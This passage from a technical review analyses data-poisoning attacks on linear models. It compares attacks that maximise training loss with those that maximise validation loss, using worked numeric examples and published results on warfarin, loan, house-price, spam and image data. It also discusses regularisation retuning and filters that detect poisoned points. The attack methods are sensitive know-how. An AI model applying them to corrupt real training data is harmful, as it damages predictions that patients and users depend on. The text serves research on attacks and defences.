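A gradient describes the objective only near the current point, and the bilevel problem is usually not concave even when the defender's training is convex. In the running example, W_tr has local maxima at 0 and 1, and gradient ascent ends at 0 if it starts below 0.45 and at 1 if it starts above. Grazzi and colleagues therefore prove only that their method approaches a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, and this need not be the best attack. For example, a poisoned point that leaves the clean fit unchanged is stationary for W_tr but does no damage.

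Attackers therefore start well away from the clean fit, in classification typically from copies of training examples with flipped labels. For regression, Jagielski and colleagues copied random training examples and tried two ways to set the responses: replacing y with 1 − y, or rounding 1 − y to 0 or 1. When they attacked LASSO on the house data at a poisoning rate of 20%, using W_tr and moving only the features, the mean squared error was 0.054 with the unrounded responses and 0.172 with the rounded ones. Both runs used the same objective and method, so changing the starting responses alone more than tripled the error. Choosing the starting features more carefully made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers.

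Because of that result, any comparison between W_tr and W_val needs caution, since a gap between two attacks may come from where they started. On a dataset of PDF files, StatP did 40% better against ridge regression than the gradient attacks, although it optimises nothing, which is further evidence that the search can stop early. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that pushing features to their limits is especially effective against ridge, where they expect the maximum to lie in the corners.

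With several poisoned points, the order of optimisation also matters. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues compared two ways of optimising points in batches. In the older one, the attacker adds one batch at a time and ignores those still to come. In theirs, all the points are present from the start, and the attacker improves each batch while holding the rest fixed. On house prices, their method raised the error by up to 7.8%, with the largest gain at a poisoning rate of 8%. The advantage shrank as λ grew and was below 1% on a healthcare dataset with only three numerical features.

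An attacker could avoid local maxima by solving the problem globally, but the commercial solver that Guedes-Ayala and colleagues tried found the optimum only for toy problems with one poisoned point and at most two numerical and two categorical features. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* restates the attacker's problem exactly, in a form that suits global solvers better. Even then, in 128 runs of up to an hour each, the solver never proved that it had found the maximum. Its upper bound on the clean loss remained 4% to 78% above the best value found, depending on the dataset and poisoning rate. The paper measures the damage from attacks found by a local solver, which keeps the best of five random starts.

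### Features and penalties that break the gradient

Some features, such as a keyword count or a house's neighbourhood, can't change in small steps. For these, Xiao and colleagues suggest changing one feature at a time, starting with those that have the largest gradient entries, and keeping the change that raises the score most. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues set every categorical feature of a poisoned point to the category with the highest fitted weight, then to the one with the lowest, and keep whichever version pushes the prediction further from the point's response. They retrain after each change and undo it if the score has not improved.

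LASSO causes a different problem because its penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, has a kink wherever a weight is zero, and LASSO sets many weights to exactly zero. The slope of the penalty at a kink could be anything between −1 and 1, so the λ term in the slope of W_tr isn't defined. Xiao and colleagues resolve this by noting that the defender's fit must still satisfy the condition for a minimum, which leaves only one value for the slope. W_val avoids this problem because it has no penalty term.

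Zero weights affect the implicit gradient under both objectives, though. When a weight is firmly at zero, a tiny shift of the poisoned point doesn't move it, and only the non-zero weights respond. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* makes this precise with a theorem that, under a stability condition, the derivative of the fit exists and involves the curvature only in the directions in which the fit is free to move. The linear system that Xiao and colleagues give for LASSO lacks this restriction, so as written it lets the zero weights move too. Even the restricted derivative is only valid locally, because it jumps when a larger shift adds a feature to the model or removes one.

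The newer paper handles the jumps by slightly smoothing the defender's problem and combining gradients from several nearby points. The attack on an elastic net's training responses described earlier uses this method. With five nearby points per step, the method raised the average validation error from 8.48 to 17.0 in under 3 seconds, while trying 2,000 random perturbations raised it to only 11.3 in about 26 seconds.

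## How can each objective misjudge the damage?

An attacker who fully maximises W_tr or W_val can still end up with a weaker attack, because either objective may rank attacks in the wrong order. W_tr can do this because it includes the regularisation term, which isn't part of the error on future data. W_val can do it because it averages over a limited number of examples, which may not represent the source well.

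### The penalty in the training loss

Suppose the defender in the running example adds a ridge penalty of (λ/2)w², with λ = 0.2. Suppose also that the four clean responses have the same mean and variance as their source, 0.45 and 0.0325. The expected squared error on a future case is then 0.0325 + (w − 0.45)², and we can check the attacker's score against this error.

The penalty pulls the prediction towards zero. If m is the mean training response, the defender minimises (w − m)² + 0.1w², which gives w = m/1.1. As before, the attacker may add one response between 0 and 1.

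| Response added | Fitted w | Expected squared error | Penalty | W_tr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.409 | 0.0342 | 0.0167 | 0.0509 |
| 0 | 0.327 | 0.0476 | 0.0107 | 0.0583 |
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.0360 | 0.0259 | 0.0619 |

An attacker who maximises W_tr adds 1, which raises the expected error by only 0.0018. Adding 0 would have raised it by 0.0134, about seven times as much. The attacker also overestimates the damage, because W_tr rises by 0.0110.

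Most of that rise comes from the penalty. Adding 1 makes w larger, so the penalty goes up by 0.0092. Adding 0 makes w smaller, and the penalty falls by 0.0060, which hides almost half of the real damage.

W_tr measures distance from the clean model, whose prediction of 0.409 is already too low. Adding 1 moves the prediction further than adding 0 does (by 0.100 against 0.082), but it carries the prediction past the true mean, so the final error is small. Adding 0 makes the low prediction even lower.

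In this example, W_tr is highest for an added response of 1, whatever λ is. That is the attacker's best choice without regularisation, but not once λ exceeds about 0.044. When λ is above about 0.24, adding 1 improves the model. At λ = 0.5, it almost exactly cancels the shrinkage and cuts the expected error from 0.0406 to 0.0325, while W_tr rises from 0.0730 to 0.0827.

The same thing can happen in a model with features. An attack that shrinks useful weights towards zero makes the model ignore informative features, which harms its predictions but lowers the penalty. W_tr therefore undervalues such attacks and overvalues those that inflate the weights. (Ridge regression usually leaves the constant b out of the penalty, so w in the example stands in for a feature weight.)

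How much this matters depends on λ, and a well-tuned λ is often small. For the source in the example, the λ that minimises the clean model's expected error is about 0.32/n. With four training examples, λ is 0.08, which is enough to mislead the attacker, but with 100 it is only 0.003. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) found in experiments on four regression datasets that cross-validation on clean data gave such a low λ that the models performed much as they did without regularisation, so they set λ to zero. On data like theirs, the penalty would hardly affect W_tr.

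### Sampling noise in the validation loss

W_val has no penalty term, so it avoids this problem. In the example it equals a constant plus (w − v)², where v is the mean of the validation responses, so the attacker chooses whichever fit is further from v. The two possible fits are 0.327 and 0.509, and their midpoint is 0.418. If v is above the midpoint, the attacker adds 0, which is the stronger attack. If v is below it, the attacker adds 1.

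The true mean is 0.45, so a large enough validation set leads to the right choice. A small one may not. The responses have a standard deviation of 0.18, so the mean of m of them has a standard error of 0.18/√m. A normal approximation, which is rough for very small sets, gives the chance that v falls below 0.418:

| Validation examples | Chance of choosing the weaker attack |
|---|---|
| 4 | 36% |
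| 25 | 19% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 400 | 0.02% |

The fault in W_tr is bias, a systematic error that collecting more examples does not remove as long as λ stays the same. The fault in W_val is variance, the scatter from one sample to another, which shrinks as the sample grows.

### Dropping the penalty from W_tr

An attacker can remove the bias by leaving the penalty out of W_tr, as Guedes-Ayala and colleagues do in their attack on ridge regression. W_tr in the first table then equals the expected squared error, and the attacker correctly adds 0.

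This works so neatly only because the example assumes that the training mean equals the true mean. In practice the training responses are a random sample too, and the attacker would be scoring the model on the same examples the defender used to fit it. For a fairer comparison, suppose both the training set and the validation set are random samples from the source, with λ still at 0.2 and a poisoning rate of 20%. The attacker makes every poisoned response 0 or every one 1. The same normal approximation gives the chance that each score leads to the weaker attack:

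| Examples in each set | W_tr | W_tr without the penalty | W_val |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 41% | 28% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 1% | 8% |

W_tr with the penalty included is almost always wrong at this λ, however much data the attacker has. Of the other two scores, W_val does better with four examples and the penalty-free W_tr with 100. An unusually high training mean raises both possible fits and the point from which the penalty-free score measures distance, so much of the sampling error cancels. The validation set has independent sampling error, which adds to that of the training set.

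This advantage may not hold for larger models. Overfitting can put the clean fit far from the truth, and W_tr measures distance from that fit. For ordinary least squares with k parameters, n training records and noise variance σ², the expected training error is σ²(1 − k/n), while the expected error on new responses at the same inputs is σ²(1 + k/n). The house-price data described earlier had 276 parameters for about 467 training records, so an unregularised fit would have a training error only about a quarter of its error on new responses.

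### What if the defender retunes λ?

So far λ has stayed fixed during the attack, but defenders usually choose λ from data, and poisoning can change their choice. Suppose the defender in the example has a trusted validation set with mean 0.45 and variance 0.0325, and after each attack picks the λ with the lowest validation loss.

| Response added | Chosen λ | Fitted w | W_tr with that λ | W_val |
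|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.45 | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.0406 | 0.0406 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.45 | 0.0820 | 0.0325 |

If the attacker adds 1, the defender can undo the damage completely by shrinking the prediction back to 0.45. The penalty can only pull predictions towards zero, so it can't repair the damage from adding 0. W_val reflects this difference correctly. W_tr more than doubles when the attacker adds 1, even though that attack does no harm, and the penalty term accounts for the whole increase.

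Changing λ changes the formula for W_tr, so comparing scores across values of λ makes little sense. W_val is the average loss on the same examples whatever λ is. The attacker could fix λ inside W_tr at its clean value, which would make the scores comparable but bring back the bias whenever that value is not zero. The defender can't use W_tr to choose λ either. On clean data, the lowest achievable regularised loss never falls as λ rises, so minimising it over λ would always favour no regularisation.

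If the defender retunes λ, a test that keeps it at its clean value of 0 overstates the worst-case damage by about half. With λ fixed, the worst attack adds 1 and raises the error by 0.0121. With retuning, the worst attack adds 0 and raises the error by 0.0081.

### An attack that takes retuning into account

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, built this response into the attacker's problem. Their version for availability attacks has two players in the outer level:

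- **Outer level:** the defender chooses λ to minimise W_val, while the attacker chooses the poisoned points D_p to maximise it.
- **Inner level:** θ_p minimises the training loss with that λ over D_tr ∪ D_p.

A poisoning problem is called minimax when the attacker maximises the same loss that the learner minimises. In a more general version, the attacker has a separate objective, such as the loss on a few chosen inputs.

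The method needs a gradient for λ as well as for the poisoned points. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², raising λ changes the slope of the training loss by w, so the argument behind the implicit gradient gives

dW_val/dλ = −∇W_valᵀ H⁻¹ w

where ∇W_val is the slope in the weights (for simplicity, the formula leaves out the constant b). At λ = 0.2 in the running example, this is −0.027 after the attacker adds 1, so the defender should raise λ. It is +0.037 after the attacker adds 0, so the defender should lower it. For W_tr the derivative would have an extra term, Ω(w), because λ appears in the score itself.

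Carnerero-Cano and colleagues estimate both gradients by tracing the steps of training backwards. In each iteration, they move the poisoned points up the gradient of W_val and move λ down it. They are looking for a saddle point, where neither side can gain by slightly changing its choice.

The damage depends on whether the defender chooses λ before or after the attack. Read literally, their formula has the defender choose first. In the running example, the best λ to commit to is about 0.044, and the worst attack then leaves an expected error 0.0096 above the variance. Retuning λ after the attack reduces this excess to 0.0081. The saddle point that the search finds in a larger problem may not match either case exactly.

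A defender who moves second and finds the best λ can never have a higher validation loss than one who kept λ fixed, because the fixed value was among the options. This is true by definition, so the experiments are useful for showing how much retuning lowers that loss and whether the benefit carries over to test data.

### How much retuning helps in experiments

The 2020 paper opens with an example in which the researchers trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, on 32 points in two classes plus one poisoned point. The poisoned point could move the boundary between the classes considerably without regularisation, but barely moved it when regularisation was strong. They then placed the poisoned point in many positions and used 64 validation points to find the best λ for each. The best λ was much larger in the positions where the point would otherwise have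 done the most harm.

They then ran tests on real images. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González et al., 2021) presents the logistic regression results more briefly, and *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González et al., 2023) reports larger tests and adds LASSO-type penalties.

| | 2020 and 2021 | 2023 |
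|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Handwritten 0 or 8; T-shirt or pullover; dog or fish | Handwritten 0 or 8; trousers or pullover; aeroplane or frog |
| Training examples | 512 | 5,000 |
| Validation examples | 171 | 500, or 1,000 for aeroplane or frog |
| Most poisoned points | 85 (16.6%) | 1,750 (35%) |
| Models | Logistic regression; in 2020 also a neural network for dog or fish | Logistic regression and neural networks for all three tasks |

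In these experiments the poisoned points replace clean ones, so the training set stays the same size. All results are averages over ten random splits of the data. The researchers compared a λ learned during the attack with fixed values, including a very large one and one at or near zero. For logistic regression, they also used five-fold cross-validation on clean data to choose a fixed value. This last setting resembles the procedure of Xiao and colleagues, who picked the best λ for each method and kept it at every poisoning rate.

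The attacks on logistic regression raised test error considerably when the model had little or no regularisation, or when λ was tuned on clean data. With a very large λ, the error rose much less, but the model was worse when there was no attack. With the learned λ, the model did about as well without an attack as one tuned on clean data or left unregularised, and about as well under heavy poisoning as one with a very large λ.

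Neural networks showed the same pattern. In the 2020 test, the network with almost no regularisation reached a test error of 12% at the highest poisoning rate. With a learned λ, the error rose moderately and levelled off at a poisoning rate of about 10%. The 2023 paper found that regularisation made more difference for neural networks than for logistic regression. The researchers attribute this to complex models giving the attacker more freedom.

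The learned λ generally grew with the poisoning rate, and in the 2023 logistic regression tests it then levelled off. When each network layer had its own λ, the values for the later layers rose faster than the value for the first. The researchers take this as a sign that the later layers are more vulnerable, although the effect was more even across layers under the strongest attacks.

From these results, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that tests with a fixed λ, such as those of Xiao and colleagues, give an "overly pessimistic" view of how well regularised models resist poisoning. The evidence supports this for defenders who retune λ on trusted data, but it doesn't show that a defender can simply choose a large λ in advance. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) likewise found that strong regularisation made image classifiers hard to poison,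 but also that it cut the clean models' accuracy on the target class from 99% to 92%.

The attacks in all three papers maximise validation loss, so they don't show how badly an attacker using W_tr would do against a defender who retunes. That part of the argument is based on the definitions and the small example.

The 2023 paper offers evidence of sampling noise in W_val. The researchers varied the size of the validation set and measured the damage on a separate test set. Without regularisation, a larger validation set made the attack stronger on the digits and on the aeroplane and frog photographs, because the poisoned points no longer overfitted a handful of validation examples. The size made little difference on the clothing images.

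When λ was learned, a smaller validation set led to lower test error on the digits and clothing but higher test error on the photographs. Both sides used the same validation set, so more data helps the defender choose λ but also helps the attacker place the poisoned points. The net effect depends on the task.

### The trusted validation set

Retuning protects the model only if the defender has clean validation examples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this is often realistic, since a defender may be able to vouch for a few data sources even if most are untrusted. They acknowledge that cross-validation on the contaminated training set could not replace clean examples.

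In the running example, retuning λ on contaminated data gives the defender no protection. Suppose the attacker adds responses of 1 and the validation set is contaminated at the same 20% rate as the training set. The validation mean is then 0.56 instead of 0.45, so the defender sees no reason to shrink a prediction of 0.56 and chooses λ = 0. The attack therefore does its full damage of 0.0121.

A defender with trusted examples could also train on them alone, which would keep the poisoned points out entirely, or use them to find suspicious training examples. In the 2023 experiments, the trusted set was a tenth or a fifth of the size of the training set. The researchers mention that more specialised methods exist and present theirs as a way to get some protection with standard tools. Whether it is the best use of 500 clean examples probably depends on how difficult the task is.

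They also assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, including knowledge of the trusted set. An attacker without it could still simulate the retuning with other clean examples, but might predict the wrong λ. A wrong prediction can weaken some attacks but not others. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), one attack designed for λ = 0.09 caused less than 10% test error against a defender using 0.009, while another still caused 22%.

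Not every defender retunes λ. A company might choose it once and then retrain the model every night on new data. A test with that fixed λ matches its situation. The 2021 paper advises organisations that train on untrusted data to adjust such settings regularly.

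## Which objective has produced stronger attacks on linear models?

Neither objective has clearly produced stronger attacks on linear models. Jagielski and colleagues tested both against linear regression on three datasets, and each produced the strongest attack in three cases out of six. The largest gap they report is a factor of seven in favour of validation loss, but much of it probably comes from where the attacks started. Newer research has mostly focused on the search for good poisoned points and used a single objective, so a stronger attack in one of these papers may be due only to a better solver.

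### The direct comparison

Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each of the three datasets described earlier (warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices) and split them equally into training, validation and test sets of about 467 records. They attacked ridge regression and LASSO at poisoning rates from 4% to 20%, in steps of 4%, and averaged the results over five runs. At 20%, the attacker adds about 117 poisoned points. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, which often gives a value so small that the penalty in W_tr has little effect.

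Each attack had three settings. One was the objective. Another was the starting response of each poisoned point, which was either 1 − y or that value rounded to 0 or 1. The last was whether the search moved only the features of the poisoned points or their responses too. That makes eight possible attacks, and these were the strongest:

| Dataset | Model | Starting responses | What the search moved | Objective |
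|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Ridge | Rounded | Features and responses | W_tr |
| Warfarin | LASSO | Rounded | Features and responses | W_tr |
| Loans | Ridge | Rounded | Features | W_val |
| Loans | LASSO | Rounded | Features and responses | W_val |
| Houses | Ridge | Rounded | Features and responses | W_tr |
| Houses | LASSO | Unrounded | Features and responses | W_val |

W_tr produced the stronger attack in both warfarin cases, W_val did so in both loan cases, and each did so in one of the two house cases. The loan data had the most training records per feature, about 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the warfarin data and 1.7 for the house data. We might expect W_val to have its smallest advantage on the loan data, because training error is a better guide to error on new examples when there are more records per feature. Six cases on three datasets are too few to support any rule. Jagielski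 and colleagues suggest that the best settings depend on properties such as the data's sparsity, its linearity and its ratio of records to features, but they do not test these one at a time.

Where the attacks that used W_tr as their objective were stronger, they did serious harm. On the warfarin data, at a poisoning rate of 20%, they changed the predicted dose for half of the patients by at least 139% under LASSO and by at least 151% under ridge regression.

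With the other settings equal, W_val beat W_tr by a factor of 7.09 for LASSO on houses, by 17.5% for LASSO on loans and by 30.4% for ridge on loans. The paper gives no matching figures for the three cases where W_tr did better, so those margins could be small or large. The comparison also gave the attacker who used W_val another 467 labelled records.

### How much of the gain comes from the objective?

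The table shows how the published mean squared error for LASSO, at a poisoning rate of 20%, changed when one setting varied and the others stayed the same.

| Setting changed | Other settings | Loans | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded to rounded start | W_tr, moving features | 0.027 → 0.033 | 0.054 → 0.172 |
| Unrounded to rounded start | W_tr, moving features and responses | 0.029 → 0.032 | 0.052 → 0.172 |
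| Moving responses as well as features | W_tr, unrounded start | 0.027 → 0.029 | 0.054 → 0.052 |
| Moving responses as well as features | W_tr, rounded start | 0.033 → 0.032 | 0.172 → 0.172 |
| W_tr to W_val | Moving both; rounded start for loans, unrounded for houses | 0.032 → 0.0376 | 0.052 → 0.369 |

The factor of seven comes from results of 0.369 for W_val and 0.052 for W_tr when both attacks began from unrounded responses, which was a poor start for W_tr. From rounded responses, W_tr reached 0.172, which reduces the factor to about 2.1. At lower poisoning rates, the gap between W_val and the best listed W_tr attack was wider, with a factor of 4.6 at 12% and 2.5 at 16%.

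The paper lists no result for W_val from the rounded start on houses. If its table of winners is right, that attack did no better than 0.369. So from the rounded start, W_val beat W_tr by at most a factor of 2.1, and may not have beaten it at all.

The paper describes the winning attack's start as rounded in one passage, but as unrounded in another passage and two tables. The W_tr attack from the rounded start had an error of 0.172, so the factor of 7.09 fits only the unrounded start, and the tables are probably correct.

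The four-response example shows how starting both searches from the same response can make a comparison misleading. With a validation mean of 0.40 and a starting response of 0.35, the search on W_tr went the wrong way and got stuck at 0, while the search on W_val ended at 1. The attack built on W_val raises W_tr by about 50% more than the one built on W_tr, so it is better by either score.

One way to tell a bad search from a bad objective is to compute both scores for both finished attacks. If the attack built on W_val also has the higher W_tr, the search on W_tr failed. If the attack built on W_tr has the higher W_tr but does less harm on the test set, the objective is at fault. Jagielski and colleagues report only the final error, so we can't run this check. But maximising W_tr from a different starting point produced more than three times the error, so the attack that ended at 0.052 almost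 certainly stopped well short of the highest W_tr.

W_val may have done better from the poor start because it usually has some slope even at the clean model, which could get the search moving. In the approximate gradients that Jagielski and colleagues derive for W_tr, the step in a poisoned point's response is proportional to how far the attack has already moved the model's prediction at that point. If the starting points barely move the model, the steps are tiny, and the search stops once the score changes by less than 0.00001. The paper reports no test of this explanation on the house data, and it doesn't explain why the W_val attack had the same error at rates of 12%, 16% and 20%.

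The starting point matters less on the loan data, where W_val leads the W_tr attack with the same settings by 17.5% and the best W_tr attack by 14%. The lead over the attack with the same settings grew with the poisoning rate, from 3% at a rate of 12% to 7% at 16%. It should have shrunk according to the earlier argument about small attacks, because the two scores should differ most when the attack has barely changed the model. The lead therefore probably has some other cause, which may again be the search.

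StatP, which pushes random points to the limits without optimising either objective, gives more reason to suspect the search. It did 11% better than the winning W_val attack against LASSO on the loan data. It also takes only a hundredth of a second to generate, whereas the optimisation took 160 seconds on average. Since both searches missed a stronger attack by a similar margin, a 14% lead for one objective is weak evidence that it is the better one.

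The 30.4% gain for ridge on loans is harder to check, because the paper gives the ratio without the errors behind it. The winning attack in that case moved only features, which fits poorly with the paper's remark elsewhere that W_val is most likely to help when the search also moves responses.

A further experiment, on PDF malware, comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective. The responses are class labels, so rounding 1 − y changes nothing, and letting the search change the responses makes no difference either. The best attack could therefore differ from the baseline, which used W_tr, only in its objective. Jagielski and colleagues expected the switch to W_val to have little effect on its own, and the two attacks did cause very similar errors in both ridge regression and LASSO. The paper doesn't state which objective the best attack used on these files. If it was W_val, the choice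 of objective hardly mattered here.

### Choosing the attack without seeing the result

The table of winners lists the attack that did the most measured damage in each case. Jagielski and colleagues used the same criterion to choose the search's step size from seven values. This is reasonable in a worst-case study, but an attacker wouldn't know the damage in advance.

An attacker who uses only W_tr could run the search from several starts and keep the attack with the highest W_tr. With λ fixed, those scores are comparable, and on the house data this would probably have selected the rounded start. But W_tr is biased toward attacks built to raise it, so it can't fairly compare an attack built on W_tr with one built on W_val. To choose between those, the attacker needs labelled examples that neither search used, even if they picked W_tr to avoid collecting such examples.

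Picking the best of several noisy results also makes the chosen one look slightly better than it is. The tables give averages over five runs without their spread, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences would recur if the experiments were repeated. The factor of 2.1 on the house dataset probably reflects a real difference, but a gap between 0.032 and 0.033 may not.

### Newer attacks that maximise training loss

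In several recent papers, the attacker maximises the error on the clean training data, leaving out the regularisation penalty. *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2026) applies this objective to linear regression. The attacker chooses the features of the poisoned points, and the defender trains with a ridge penalty. In the paper's experiments, the attacks beat a benchmark algorithm from earlier work. This result alone doesn't favour training loss, because the improvement could come from a better search method, a better objective or both.

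The gain that Guedes-Ayala and colleagues obtained against ridge regression is easier to interpret. They changed how the attacker optimises batches of poisoned points but kept the same objective, so the gain comes from the search. They also derived bounds on the model's parameters, because exact solvers struggle with unbounded variables, but the solver could still handle only the toy problems mentioned earlier.

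In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt apply the penalty-free score to classification. They trained on 30% of each of eight datasets and tested on the rest, with five random splits. The attacker could add 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% as many points as there were clean examples. The added points had fixed labels, alternating between the two classes, and the attacker chose only their features. The results below come from the local solver described earlier.

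| Dataset | Fall in test accuracy with 5% added (percentage points) | With 20% added |
|---|---|---|
| Banknotes, real or forged | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Spam email | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Colleges | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Forensic glass | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Breast cancer biopsies | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Radar signals | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Orange juice brands | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Direction of the S&P 500 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Maximising training loss can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on new examples. The exception is the stock market, where the clean model was right only 51% of the time and had little accuracy to lose.

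On the spam data, the attacker's score, which is the total loss on the clean training data, kept rising after accuracy had almost stopped falling. It averaged about 908 with 5% poisoned data added and 998 with 20%, a rise of 10%, while the fall in accuracy grew by only 0.7 points. This can happen because logistic loss increases whenever the predicted probability of the correct label falls, while accuracy changes only when that probability crosses one half.

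Averaged over the roughly 1,380 training emails, the loss is 0.66 with 5% added and 0.72 with 20%. A model that gave every email a 50% chance of being spam would have a loss of 0.69. From 10% upwards, the correlation between the poisoned model's predictions and the true labels on the test set was close to zero, so the model could barely tell spam from other email. Beyond that point, the attacker was raising the loss of a classifier that was already nearly useless. An attacker who maximised logistic loss on a validation set could run into the same problem, because the mismatch between loss and accuracy depends little on which examples the attacker uses to compute the loss.

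The spam data is also one of the few cases where the search can be ruled out as an explanation. On one of the five splits, Moreira Costa and colleagues also ran the global solver described earlier. Its best attack scored 913 with 5% added and 999 with 20%, close to the local solver's averages over all five splits. The global solver's upper limits on the score show that no attack could beat the best one found by more than 6% with 5% added, or by more than about 12% with 20%. The attacks were therefore close to the highest possible training loss, and an attacker who wanted to do much more damage would need a different score. On the biopsy data, the limit was 62% above the best attack with 5% added, so a better search might still help a great deal there.

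### From validation error to test error

An attacker who maximises W_val can overfit the validation set, just as a defender can overfit the training set. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* shows how large this effect can be in an attack on training responses. The defender fits an elastic net with 50 features to 100 training examples, and the attacker alters their responses to raise the error on 100 validation examples. Another 300 examples form the test set. The results are averages over five random datasets.

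| Attack | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.48 | Not reported |
| Best of 2,000 random alterations | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Gradient method, 5 nearby points per step | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| Gradient method, 101 nearby points per step | 16.8 | 13.4 |

The attack still works on new data, but less well than W_val indicates. The paper gives no test error for the clean model, but it should be near 8.48 because the defender used neither the validation set nor the test set for fitting. On that assumption, the gradient method with 5 nearby points raised the validation error by 8.5 and the test error by 4.8, so the test increase was about 57% of the validation increase. For random alterations, it was about 79%.

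The stronger search thus lost more of its apparent gain on the test set. The gradient method did three times as much damage as random search on the validation set, but only a little over twice as much on the test set. Anyone who compares attack methods by validation error alone will overstate the better optimiser's advantage, though in this experiment they would still pick the right method.

The cause is probably the small size of the validation set. Altering the responses shifts the model's 50 weights, and the attacker looks for the shift that raises the loss most on these 100 examples. Some combinations of features will vary more among them than in the full source, and the attack can exploit those. The experiment does not include a W_tr attack, so it can't show whether the attack would have weakened less if it had targeted the training data.

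A small calculation suggests that W_tr would have had a problem of its own. Suppose the defender fits two weights by least squares, with no constant or penalty, and the clean fit has the correct weights. In the source, the two features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. They are also uncorrelated among the n training examples, but their mean squares there happen to be 1.5 and 0.5. The attacker may alter the responses to shift either weight, as long as the squares of the alterations sum to at most c.

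| Weight shifted | Square of the shift | Rise in W_tr | Rise in expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature with mean square 1.5 | 0.67c/n | c/n | 0.67c/n |
| Feature with mean square 0.5 | 2c/n | c/n | 2c/n |

One attack does three times as much harm as the other, but both have the same W_tr. The weight for the less variable feature is easier to shift because the training examples contain less information about it. But for the same reason, shifting it has little effect on the predictions for those examples, which are all that W_tr measures. The two effects cancel exactly. Both attacks reach the highest possible W_tr, so a perfect solver would not help.

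W_val would distinguish between the two attacks if the validation set were large enough to show that the features vary equally. If there were many training examples per feature, they would resemble the source, and the two attacks would do about the same harm. So W_val's advantage in this kind of attack should be largest when the defender has few training examples and the attacker has many validation examples.

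### Attacks that avoid the bilevel problem

If the search is often the weak point, an attacker might do as well without it. Cinà, Vascon and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers in *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021). Their attack places poisoned points where examples of one class are most common and gives them the label of the other class, so that no straight boundary can separate the two. It needs only labelled examples from a similar source, and it does not compute W_tr or W_val or simulate the defender's training.

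The attack finds the crowded region by estimating how densely the examples of a class are packed around a point, then moving the poisoned point towards higher density. It also builds each poisoned point as a weighted mixture of a few real examples, so for images of handwritten digits, the search adjusts about 15 mixing weights instead of 784 pixels.

Cinà and colleagues compared this simpler attack with two gradient attacks on W_val, the one by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov for SVMs and the one by Demontis and colleagues for logistic regression. They used pairs of digits (400 training and 1,000 validation images) and pairs of classes of small colour photographs (300 training and 500 validation images). They averaged accuracy on 1,000 test images over five runs. The simpler attack lowered accuracy about as much as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when the defender's regularisation was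 weak.

It was also much faster. These are the average times to generate enough points for a poisoning rate of 20%, under the stronger of the two levels of regularisation they tried:

| Task | Model | Gradient attack on W_val | Density attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 4 and 0 | SVM | 123 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Digits 4 and 0 | Logistic regression | 261 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Frog and ship photographs | SVM | 116 seconds | 7 seconds |
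| Frog and ship photographs | Logistic regression | 4.7 hours | 9 seconds |

Cinà and colleagues describe the gradient attacks as exact solutions of the bilevel problem, but their results make this doubtful. An attack that found the true maximum of W_val could do worse than a simpler one only if the validation set misrepresented the test set, or if high loss did not mean low accuracy. Both can happen, as the elastic net and spam experiments show. But with 1,000 validation digits, it seems at least as likely that the search stopped at a local maximum. In a two-feature example in the paper, the densest region was far from the place where a single poisoned point would raise the validation loss most.

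The density attack's points are easy to find, a weakness that neither W_tr nor W_val would reflect. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, observed that the points cluster near the average of the class they target. One of their defences flags training examples that are unusually close to their nearest neighbours, and another uses distances from the class averages. In tests on digits and photographs, both found every poisoned point without flagging any clean examples. They designed these defences for this attack, so the results don't show how well the same filters would catch points from a gradient attack.

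## What happens when a model can fit every training point?

When a model can fit every training point exactly, clean training error can fail to reflect any of an attack's damage. The error is zero both before and after the attack, however badly the poisoned model predicts everything else. The linear models described so far had too few parameters to fit every point. Even on the house-price data, where W_val had its largest lead, the clean records outnumbered the model's parameters.

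### An attack that clean training error misses

Suppose a linear model has two weights and no constant, and the defender has one clean example, with features (1, 0) and response 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example exactly, because the second weight has no effect on its prediction. Suppose training picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which ridge regression approaches as λ shrinks to zero. The weights are then (1, 0).

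The attacker adds a poisoned point with features (0, 1) and response 1. To fit both points, each weight has to be 1.

| Example | Features | Response | Prediction with weights (1, 0) | Prediction with weights (1, 1) | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Poisoned | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Validation | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 → 1 |

The validation error goes from 0 to 1, while the clean training error stays at 0. Including the poisoned point would still give a training error of 0, since the model fits that point too.

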